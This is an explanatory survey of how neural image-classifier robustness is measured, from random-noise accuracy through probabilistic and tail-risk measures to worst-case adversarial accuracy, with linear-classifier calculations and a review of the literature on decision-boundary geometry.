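# Measures of Neural Network Robustness Between Random Noise and Worst-Case Attack

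## What do random-noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy measure, and what lies between them?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which use a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to compute a probability for each class from the image's pixels. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Robustness is the degree to which those answers stay correct when the input changes a little, whether the change comes from a noisy camera sensor or from someone trying to make the network fail.

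Researchers have mostly measured robustness at two extremes. They apply random changes to the input and average the results, or they search for the most damaging change. The same network can score above 90% on the first test and close to zero on the second. Several measures now fall between these extremes.

All of these measures start from a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 90%, about 0.7 when p is 50%, and 10 when p is about 1 in 22,000. Cross-entropy is useful for training because it changes smoothly with the parameters, which gives an optimizer a slope to follow, while the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere. But the cross-entropy loss does not always determine whether the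 answer is right. With ten classes, any loss below 0.69 guarantees a right answer and any loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong one, but between those values the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

Standard training, often called empirical risk minimization, adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower the average loss over labeled training examples. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the trained classifier gets right.

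### The two endpoints

A robustness test has to define a perturbation neighborhood, the set of changed versions of an input that the test allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the neighborhood that has since become the usual one for images, in which each pixel value may change by at most a radius ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Applying the original label to the changed image assumes that such small changes never alter what the picture shows.

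The neighborhood defines which perturbations are possible, but not how often each one occurs. To specify that, a test needs a probability distribution over the perturbations, called a sampling distribution. Uniform sampling over the neighborhood is the common default, but the definitions don't require it.

Write h for the classifier, ℓ for the loss, x for an input with correct label y, δ for a perturbation, Δ for the neighborhood and r for the sampling distribution. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the two extremes in a common notation, which comes to this:

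$$\text{random-noise risk}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big]$$

$$\text{adversarial risk}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Both formulas average over the data and differ only in the inner operation. The random-noise formula takes an expectation over perturbations, while the adversarial formula takes a supremum, the smallest number that the loss never exceeds in the neighborhood (the maximum, if there is one). With the 0-1 loss, subtracting each risk from one gives random-noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy. A single misclassified perturbation therefore reduces an input's contribution to adversarial accuracy to zero, but lowers its contribution to random-noise accuracy only by the probability of that perturbation.

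Adversarial accuracy is also much harder to estimate than random-noise accuracy. To estimate random-noise accuracy, researchers draw random perturbations and count how often the network still classifies the image correctly; Robey and colleagues drew 100 per test image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly. Researchers therefore approximate it with attacks, programs that search the neighborhood for an error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the neighborhood. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, two of them improved versions of PGD, and an input passes only if all four fail.

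An attack can miss errors that exist, so a reported adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. They measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but two models, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. One cause they identified is that when a network is extremely confident, the slope of its cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant restores the slope without changing any of the network's decisions, and the attack starts to work.

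Each extreme has a corresponding training method. Training on noisy inputs, which dates back to at least 1992, adds a random perturbation to each training image before computing the loss. Adversarial training replaces the original images with versions perturbed by an attack, usually PGD, so that the parameters minimize an approximation of the adversarial risk.

Networks with standard training are far more accurate under random noise than under adversarial attack. For one such network on CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues measured 94.38% clean accuracy and, at radius 8/255, 91.31% accuracy under random noise and 1.25% under PGD. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reports 94.85% clean accuracy for a standard network, 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Its noise figure is higher than its clean accuracy because it covers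 only the images that the network classified correctly without noise. Counting the other images as failures gives about 92.6%, close to what Robey and colleagues found. Papers often have small differences like this in the denominator, which make their numbers awkward to compare.

### One input in detail

In a made-up example, the perturbations of one image, weighted by the sampling distribution, fall into three groups.

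| Share of perturbations | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | right |
| 0.9% | 2 | wrong |
| 0.1% | 10 | wrong |

That a loss of 2 is an error is a stipulation here, since with ten classes it could go either way.

The mean loss is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.009 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.099 + 0.018 + 0.010 = 0.127. The maximum loss is 10. The local failure probability, the chance that a sampled perturbation makes the classifier wrong, is 0.9% + 0.1% = 1%. When accuracy is averaged over images, this one therefore contributes 0.99 to the random-noise total and 0 to the adversarial total.

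The maximum loss, the mean loss and the local failure probability respond differently to changes in the rarest group. Suppose the loss in that group doubles to 20. The maximum also doubles, the mean rises to 0.137, and the local failure probability stays at 1%, because it counts wrong answers regardless of the network's confidence. If the loss instead stays at 10 but the group shrinks from one perturbation in a thousand to one in a billion, with the rest of its share going to the harmless group, the maximum stays at 10, while the mean falls to about 0.117 and the local failure probability to about 0.9%.

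Even in this mild case, 100 random draws have a 37% chance of including no errors and a 90% chance of missing the group with loss 10.

The local failure probability is the oldest of the intermediate ideas in this literature and is still being studied. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) traces it to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues. It counts an error whenever a wrong class receives a raw score at least as high as the correct class's, so a tie is a failure. It calls one minus the failure probability "probabilistic robustness". The average of probabilistic robustness over all test inputs is random-noise accuracy. The idea yields a new measure only when one checks whether each input's failure probability is below some limit.

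### What is wrong with each extreme

Average loss can hide rare failures. In the example, the mean loss of 0.127 is barely distinguishable from the 0.1 of an image with no bad perturbations. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 network had an average loss of 0.453 under random noise of radius 0.03 and 18.142 under PGD in the same neighborhood. A loss of 18 corresponds to a probability of about 15 in a billion for the correct class.

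Critics of worst-case measures object that they count a failure in full however rare it is. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training, which treats all perturbations in the neighborhood alike, tends to overcompensate for a few rare events. The problem is most severe when the noise is unbounded. Gaussian noise can in principle change an image by any amount, even turning a picture of a cat into a picture of something else, so its worst case is meaningless, as Rice and colleagues note. They suspect that people actually want "precisely something in the middle".

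Rarity, however, protects a system only if perturbations arrive at random, and an attacker does not choose them at random. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, while someone who searches deliberately may find one directly. Even an attacker who cannot search can keep resubmitting the image from the earlier example with fresh noise. At a 1% chance of error per attempt, the chance of at least one error is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500.

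Carlini and colleagues also argue for measuring worst-case robustness when there is no attacker. Real environments are random in ways that are hard to predict, and if a strong adversary cannot make a system fail, that is good evidence that unforeseen noise won't either. This seems right, though the evidence is only as good as the attack. If the attack succeeds, it shows that an error exists but gives almost no information about how often anyone would run into it.

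The presence of an attacker does not automatically justify the usual small neighborhoods. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that what matters is who supplies the input and what that person is free to change. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automated copyright filter. The pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible, because viewers will tolerate heavy cropping, or a recording filmed off a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Adversarial accuracy at radius 8/255 measures the worst case only over changes within that radius, but this attacker can also make changes outside it.

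When perturbations come from ordinary operation, measuring robustness is closer to classical reliability engineering. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) ties worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to reliability and safety, where engineers set an acceptable failure rate rather than requiring zero failures. For instance, the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant has a target probability of failure per demand. The division is a bit too neat, since many deployed systems face both noise and attackers. Still, the right measure depends on what produces the perturbations, and a measure is hard to interpret until that source is specified.

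### The measures in between

Many situations fit neither random-noise accuracy nor adversarial accuracy. An attacker may have a limited number of tries, or engineers may trust their noise model roughly but not in its tails. Each measure in the table has a parameter that controls how strict it is. Where ρ appears, it is a fraction of the perturbations, weighted by the sampling distribution.

| Family | Parameter | Lenient end | Strict end |
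|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with local failure probability at most ρ, written ProbAcc(ρ) | tolerance ρ | large ρ: frequent errors allowed | ρ = 0: errors only with probability zero |
| q-norm of the loss | power q | q = 1: mean loss | q → ∞: essential supremum |
| Soft maximum of the loss | exponent t | t → 0: mean loss | t → ∞: essential supremum |
| Loss quantile (value at risk) | ignored tail ρ | ρ = 1/2: median loss | ρ = 0: essential supremum |
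| CVaR (average loss in the worst tail) | size of the tail ρ | ρ = 1: mean loss | ρ → 0: essential supremum |
| Wasserstein robust risk | allowed shift of the whole data distribution | no shift: ordinary expected loss | larger shifts: higher loss |

The essential supremum, which appears in most rows, is the smallest bound that the loss exceeds only with probability zero. It can differ from the supremum in the formula for adversarial risk. If the loss were high only at one isolated point of the neighborhood, the supremum would include that point, but the essential supremum would leave it out because uniform sampling hits it with probability zero. For an actual network, the difference is mostly a technicality. The network's outputs vary continuously with its input, so a small region of further misclassifications surrounds any clear misclassification. That region has positive probability under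 uniform sampling, but the probability can be too small for any feasible number of random draws to find it.

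## Why can a classifier withstand almost all random noise and still fail under attack?

Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that all push the classifier's output in the same direction. The effect of an attack therefore grows much faster with the number of pixels than the effect of noise. This difference is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, and real networks are close enough to linear near a typical image for the calculation to be useful.

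### A linear classifier

The simplest linear classifier has two classes and computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the list of d input numbers, w is a list of d weights, and b is a constant. It chooses the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. The decision boundary is the surface where the score is zero, which is flat for a linear classifier. If an image of the first class has a positive score, that score is its margin, the amount the score can fall before the classifier gets the image wrong.

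Suppose that all weights have the same size c, some positive and some negative, and that noise changes each pixel value independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. One such change has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so it shifts the score with a standard deviation of cε/√3. The variances of independent shifts add, which gives the total shift a standard deviation of cε√(d/3). An attacker would instead lower every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these d changes takes cε off the score, for a total of cεd. The ratio is

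$$\frac{\text{worst-case shift}}{\text{standard deviation of the random shift}}=\frac{c\,\varepsilon\,d}{c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d = 3,072 and the ratio is √9,216 = 96. The random shift is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it follows a normal distribution almost exactly. If the image has a margin of 5 standard deviations of that shift, the local failure probability is near 3 in 10 million. Someone drawing perturbations at random would need about 2.4 million for an even chance of seeing an error. An attacker needs only 5/96 of the radius, or about 5%, to cause one. At a radius of 8/255, this is less than half a brightness step per value. Stored images allow only whole steps, but moving 1,280 of the 3,072 values by one step each lowers the score by the same amount.

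If every test image had this margin, random-noise accuracy would be 99.99997% and adversarial accuracy would be zero. An image needs a margin of 96 standard deviations to withstand every perturbation in the neighborhood, but only 2.33 if a fraction ρ = 1% of them may cause errors.

The same margin of 5 standard deviations protects less and less as the dimension grows:

| Input | d | Worst-case shift, in standard deviations | Share of the radius that erases the margin |
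|---|---|---|---|
| One color pixel | 3 | 3 | no attack within the radius succeeds |
| 28 × 28 grayscale image | 784 | 48.5 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 96 | 5.2% |
| 224 × 224 color image | 150,528 | 672 | 0.74% |

Equal weights give the largest ratio. In general, the ratio is √3 times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 96 with equal weights and about 77 with weights drawn from a normal distribution. A classifier that uses only one pixel value has a ratio of √3, about 1.7, however large the image is. So a high dimension produces a large ratio only when the decision depends on many input values.

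### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, separated robustness to noise from robustness to attack for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries. Both papers use Euclidean length to measure a perturbation. Let r* be the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, with a component of only about 1/√d along it. Moving an image a distance t in a random direction therefore brings it only about t/√d closer to a flat boundary, so reaching the boundary takes a distance of about √d times r*.

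They also consider an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as r*. When m = d, this is an ordinary attack, and when m = 1, the attacker can search only along a random line. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long as r*. Like the tolerance ρ, m can be varied to cover cases between random noise and worst-case attack, but m restricts the directions open to an attacker, whereas ρ discards a share of the perturbations.

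Curvature matters because the boundary is so far away along a random line. Over a distance L, a surface with curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κL²/2. With L = √(d/m)·r*, the bend is about κ(r*)²d/(2m), which is small compared with r* only if κr* is small compared with m/d. The theorem's condition has this form, requiring κr* to be at most 0.2·m/d, divided by a constant that depends on m and on the desired confidence. Here κ is 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at the boundary's worst point. For a single random line and a CIFAR-10 image, R must be at least 15,000 times the minimum distance r* to the boundary.

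This condition is demanding, and Fawzi and colleagues did not check it by measuring κ for real networks, because κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary. In some slices, the curvature was low enough to meet the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the input dimensions. They found stronger evidence by testing the √(d/m) rule directly. On 1,000 images for each of four networks, they searched random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input dimensions. The average length of the shortest successful perturbation was within 10% of the prediction in every case. For CIFAR-10, a hundredth of the dimensions is still about 30, so these measurements do not test the case of a single random line.

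Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, tested random noise directly by asking how large it must be before the local failure probability reaches a chosen level, and comparing that size with the smallest successful attack. For uniform noise on each pixel value, the ratio of noise size to attack size is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, up to constants that depend on the chosen level. This is the quantity from the linear calculation above, and it grows as √d for a randomly oriented boundary.

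How much better a classifier withstands Gaussian noise than attack depends partly on how the noise is oriented. If the noise has equal variance in all directions, the ratio is again of order √d. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images at a 1% failure level, the bounds place the ratio between 18 and 61, and its exact value is 24. If all the noise lies along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the √d factor disappears.

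Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary fits between two parallel planes near the closest boundary point, instead of assuming a limit on its curvature. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and used it to predict how much uniform noise VGG-19, a deep image network, would tolerate on 200 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The prediction was accurate for every type of uniform noise they tried. Most images also kept their label when rounded to as little as 3 bits, which damages them heavily and visibly. The predictions were less accurate for noise restricted to nearly white pixels. VGG-19 sometimes tolerated more of this noise than predicted on images with large white areas, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise is not randomly oriented relative to the boundary.

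### From an error rate in noise to a nearby error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reason in the opposite direction, from an observed error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error. They use Gaussian noise that changes each pixel value by an independent amount with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, the error rate μ determines the Euclidean distance from the clean image to the nearest error exactly:

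$$\text{distance}=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so the distance is 2.33σ. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, an error lies 0.23 from the clean image. Typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length σ√d = 5.54, which is 24 times as far. Much lower error rates add surprisingly little distance:

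| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Distance at σ = 0.1 | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise by a factor of ten million moves the decision boundary only 2.6 times farther from the image. So every image in a test set can have an error close by even when random noise almost never produces one.

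For boundaries of any shape, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It states that, among sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded to include all points within a given distance. If the error set has probability μ, then the share of noisy images within a distance t of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this bound to one half gives t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the linear formula is an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error. At a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ.

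The inequality holds for any classifier, provided the noise is Gaussian and, as is usually assumed, leaves the correct label unchanged. However, it bounds the distance to an error only from noisy images, not from the clean image. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise samples are longer than 5.71, so its error rate would be about 1%. A typical noisy image, 5.54 from the clean one, would be only about 0.17 from an error, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one.

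No real network has a boundary like that, so the formula has to be tested on clean images. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. The typical noise had length 31.4. But an attack allowed to target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

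An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a clear exception. It resisted small attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to turn gray values into black or white, which removes the effect of tiny changes to each pixel and makes the decision boundary strongly nonlinear.

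If a classifier has a measurable error rate in noise, errors must lie close to most noisy images and, for ordinary networks, close to the clean image as well. Ford and colleagues calculate that keeping errors more than 5.0 away at σ = 0.6 would require an error rate in noise below 10⁻¹⁵. But a very low error rate in noise is no evidence that an attack will fail.

### How far the flat picture holds

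*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for a flat boundary and noise whose size is a fixed multiple of the distance to that boundary. The chance that such noise causes an error shrinks exponentially with the dimension. When the noise is twice as large as the distance and there are 3,072 dimensions, the chance is below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰. This agrees with the √d result, since noise must grow in proportion to √d to keep the failure probability constant.

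They also construct an exception in which typical images get closer to the boundary as the dimension rises, and random noise keeps causing errors at a constant rate. In the linear example, a margin of half a standard deviation would give a failure probability of 31%, which random tests would easily detect. The margin has to be moderate for random tests to miss the problem.

Sutton and colleagues also measured a gap, but their results fit a flat boundary less well. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and cats, and attacked them. In the median task, the attack succeeded on 90% of test images. Around each of these images they drew 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the successful attack's length. At twice the length, 0.17% of the images had at least one error. At five times it was 2.57%, and at ten times 40.57%. With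 a flat boundary and an attack that found the true shortest distance, only about 3 images in 100,000 should have failed at ten times the length. The attack may have missed shorter perturbations, and overestimating the distance by around 60% would explain the 40.57%. The boundary may also bend toward the image farther out. The published percentages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

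In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the bending more directly, with a curvature formula that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that caused an error, then for the next smallest perpendicular to those already found, until they had 50 directions. For an ordinarily trained network, all 50 perturbations were hard to see. A linear classifier with ten classes would allow at most nine such directions, one for each wrong class, because a perturbation perpendicular to all nine leaves every difference between the scores unchanged. So the boundaries of real networks must bend around the image.

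The curvature was much larger in the subspaces that this search found than in randomly chosen ones. This is consistent with the assumption of Fawzi and colleagues, which concerns random subspaces, but it also means that a flat boundary poorly describes the directions an attacker would use. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant. Paiton and colleagues conclude that errors fill large connected regions near natural images, contrary to an early hypothesis that they are isolated points. These regions can still have a tiny volume, since 50 directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available.

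None of this explains why networks put their boundaries so close to natural images. One line of theory attributes this to the distribution of the images. If each class is spread smoothly over a high-dimensional space, most of its images must lie near the edge of any region that a classifier assigns to it. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes results of this kind that hold even for classifiers with no ordinary test errors.

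Real images do not seem to meet the assumption. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes and found that the share of the space occupied by each class falls exponentially as resolution rises. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution across a wide range of networks, and the paper leaves open whether the data or the network architectures are responsible. This objection does not apply to the isoperimetric bound of Ford and colleagues, because that bound concerns the distribution of the noise, which is Gaussian by construction.

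Estimates of the best achievable robustness also give reason to doubt that the data distribution fully explains why classifiers fail under attack. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate, from real images, how robust a classifier with a given error rate could be. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the best training methods fall far short of that limit on several image benchmarks.

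*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that networks are vulnerable to attack because the set of all inputs they assign to a class has too many dimensions. By one measure, the natural images of a class vary in only about ten dimensions, while the network's set has vastly more. A high-dimensional set is close to almost every point. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random point at distance R from the origin is typically about 0.15R from a flat 3,000-dimensional subspace through the origin, but 0.998R from a ten-dimensional one. Yet the 3,000-dimensional subspace has zero volume, so random noise would never land in it. The paper demonstrates in a toy model that excess dimension causes fragility. Its evidence from trained networks, including one with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy, shows that excess dimension and fragility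 occur together but cannot by itself show that one causes the other.

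## What does it mean to be robust to all but a small fraction of perturbations?

A classifier is robust in this sense at a given input if its local failure probability, the chance that a sampled perturbation makes it wrong, is no higher than a chosen tolerance ρ. The name for this property is (ε, ρ)-probabilistic robustness, where ε is the radius of the perturbation neighborhood. To check it for an input x with correct label y, a tester estimates

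$$p(x,y)=\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

and compares the result with ρ. Repeating this for every test input gives ProbAcc(ρ), the measure that Robey and colleagues proposed, which is the share of inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,p(x,y)\le\rho\,\big]$$

The image in the earlier worked example had a local failure probability of 1%, so it passes at ρ = 0.01 and fails at ρ = 0.005. For a standard CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, Robey and colleagues measured a ProbAcc of 86.35% at ρ = 0.1, 84.20% at ρ = 0.05 and 79.17% at ρ = 0.01. The same network has 91.31% accuracy under random noise and 1.25% under PGD, so even at ρ = 0.01 its ProbAcc is much closer to the noise result.

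The sampling distribution r also matters, though the name includes only ε and ρ. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network by adding perturbations of radius 0.08 to images it had classified correctly. The network stayed correct on 76.19% of uniform perturbations but only 61.88% of Gaussian ones.

A larger radius is not always a stricter test. Adversarial accuracy cannot rise as the neighborhood grows, because the larger neighborhood contains every perturbation in the smaller one. But the local failure probability is the fraction of the neighborhood on which the classifier fails, and that fraction can fall. For example, a classifier could be wrong whenever every pixel value moves by less than ε/2, and right on all other perturbations up to radius ε. Under uniform sampling at radius ε, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a one-half chance of moving by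 less than ε/2, so the local failure probability is 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. At radius ε/2, it is 100%. Trained networks don't seem to behave like this, although the definition doesn't rule it out. In PRBench, the standard network's average under uniform noise falls steadily, from 97.64% at radius 0.03 to 47.07% at 0.12.

### Chance constraints and randomized control

Robey and colleagues trace the idea of tolerating a small probability of failure to chance-constrained optimization, a branch of operations research, and cite work from 1958. Suppose a planner has to meet an uncertain demand. A plan that works for every possible demand may be too expensive or may not exist. A chance constraint requires only that the plan work with probability at least 1 − ρ. If the uncertain quantity is a perturbation and the requirement is a correct answer, the chance constraint is p ≤ ρ.

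Control engineers arrived at a similar idea. They design controllers for systems they know only approximately, such as an aircraft whose mass varies with its load. The worst-case approach computes the robustness margin, the largest amount of uncertainty under which the system is guaranteed to meet its requirements. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, give two reasons to want an alternative. Many worst-case problems are NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. Worst-case measures can also be too pessimistic, because they often assume a larger set of possibilities than the real one. Randomized methods instead sample values for the unknown quantities and count how often the system meets its requirements. The term "probabilistic robustness" was in use by 1996, when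 a control conference included a paper called "Probabilistic robustness analysis" (cited in *A Sequential Learning Algorithm for Probabilistically Robust Controller Tuning*, 2021).

*Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (2008) records a common objection that a method designed to accept violations may be more dangerous than worst-case design. It also notes that a worst-case margin is unrelated to the probability that a system meets its requirements. Both points apply to classifiers, and the objection is stronger when an attacker chooses the perturbations.

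### Three earlier definitions for neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) offered a probabilistic alternative to formal verification, the attempt to prove that no input in a given set violates a property. Verification gives only a yes or a no, and such a proof is often infeasible for a large network.

Their definition needs a network, a probability distribution over inputs called the input model, and a function s that is zero or positive exactly when the property fails. The measure is the probability that s(X) ≥ 0 when X is drawn from the input model. The definition does not require images or small perturbations. One of their examples is a network that picks one of five steering decisions to keep an unmanned aircraft from colliding with another, and the properties are rules the network must satisfy in certain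 flight situations. For an image classifier, the input model generates perturbed copies of one image, and s is the highest raw score of any class other than the one the network chose for the original image, minus the chosen class's raw score.

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below that level. Because this probability may be tiny, they estimate it by splitting the rare event into a sequence of more common ones.

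A violation probability for one image does not describe the whole network. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore defined a global property. They draw two inputs, x and x′, independently from a distribution D that represents real-world inputs, and consider only pairs that lie within a radius ε of each other. With f for the network's list of class probabilities, and with their symbols changed to match the ones used here, the requirement is

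$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\;\Big|\;\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\rho$$

The constant k limits how fast the outputs may change as the input changes. The condition is appealing because it covers the entire input distribution and ignores pairs that would hardly ever occur. It suits images poorly, however, because two independently chosen photographs are almost never within 8/255 of each other in every pixel, so the result depends on how the tester models D at very short distances. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. The condition also measures changes in the output, which don't always correspond to errors. In a two-class problem, a drop in the probability of the correct class from 50.1% to 49.9% changes the answer but hardly moves the output, while a drop from 99% to 60% moves the output much more and leaves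 the answer the same. The paper describes an algorithm for checking the property but reports no experiments.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) defines a global measure more simply, by averaging p(x, y) over the data. One minus that average is average probabilistic robustness, which equals random-noise accuracy. The paper also allows any loss in place of the 0-1 loss, which gives the random-noise risk.

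### Averaging and thresholding

ProbAcc and average probabilistic robustness both use each input's local failure probability, but they can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 1% of the perturbations of every input, while classifier B is wrong on all perturbations of 1% of the inputs and never wrong on the rest.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilistic robustness | 99% | 99% |
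| ProbAcc at ρ = 0.005 | 0% | 99% |
| ProbAcc at ρ = 0.02 | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0% | 99% |

B's ProbAcc is 99 points higher than A's at a tolerance of 0.5%, but A's is one point higher at 2%. The order switches at ρ = 0.01, where all of A's inputs pass at once and its ProbAcc jumps from 0 to 100%. B's stays at 99% until ρ reaches 1. The area under the curve of ProbAcc from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 is exactly the average probabilistic robustness, and it is the same for A and B.

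So the average puts only loose limits on ProbAcc. An average of 99% is compatible with any ProbAcc(0.02) from just over 50% to 100%, and with any ProbAcc(0.005) from zero to about 99.5%. No choice of ρ turns ProbAcc into the average. Robey and colleagues state that their threshold approach recovers the average loss at ρ = 1/2 if the sampling distribution is symmetric. This does not hold in general, because the loss must have equal mean and median, and a symmetric sampling distribution does not ensure that. Classifier A is a counterexample for any sampling distribution, because its ProbAcc at ρ = 1/2 is 100% and its average is 99%.

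The standard CIFAR-10 network looks more like B than like A. Its ProbAcc of 86.35% at ρ = 0.1 means the other 13.65% of images each fail on more than a tenth of perturbations. Its average failure rate is 8.69%. The remaining images contribute at most about 1.3 percentage points to that average, even if each fails as often as its ProbAcc bracket allows. At least 85% of the errors under noise therefore fall on fewer than 14% of the images.

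Which classifier is better depends on how its outputs are used. If a hospital scans each patient three times, with independent noise, and takes the majority result, the risk of a wrong result with classifier A drops from 1% to about 0.03% for every patient. With B, the same 1% of patients get a wrong result however many times the hospital repeats the scan. An attacker who can keep resubmitting an image with fresh noise would much rather face A, because A will eventually misclassify any image, whereas B will never misclassify 99% of them.

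Wang and colleagues use a medical example to argue for averaging. One network withstands every perturbation on 80% of test images, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. They would prefer a second network that is right on 95% of random perturbations overall. Their argument is persuasive if the goal is to minimize the number of misdiagnoses. But if the second network's errors were spread evenly over all patients, its ProbAcc(0.01) would be zero, while the first network's would be at least 80%. A tester who reports only ProbAcc at a small ρ is in effect treating a 5% risk for every patient as worse than a high risk for 20% of them.

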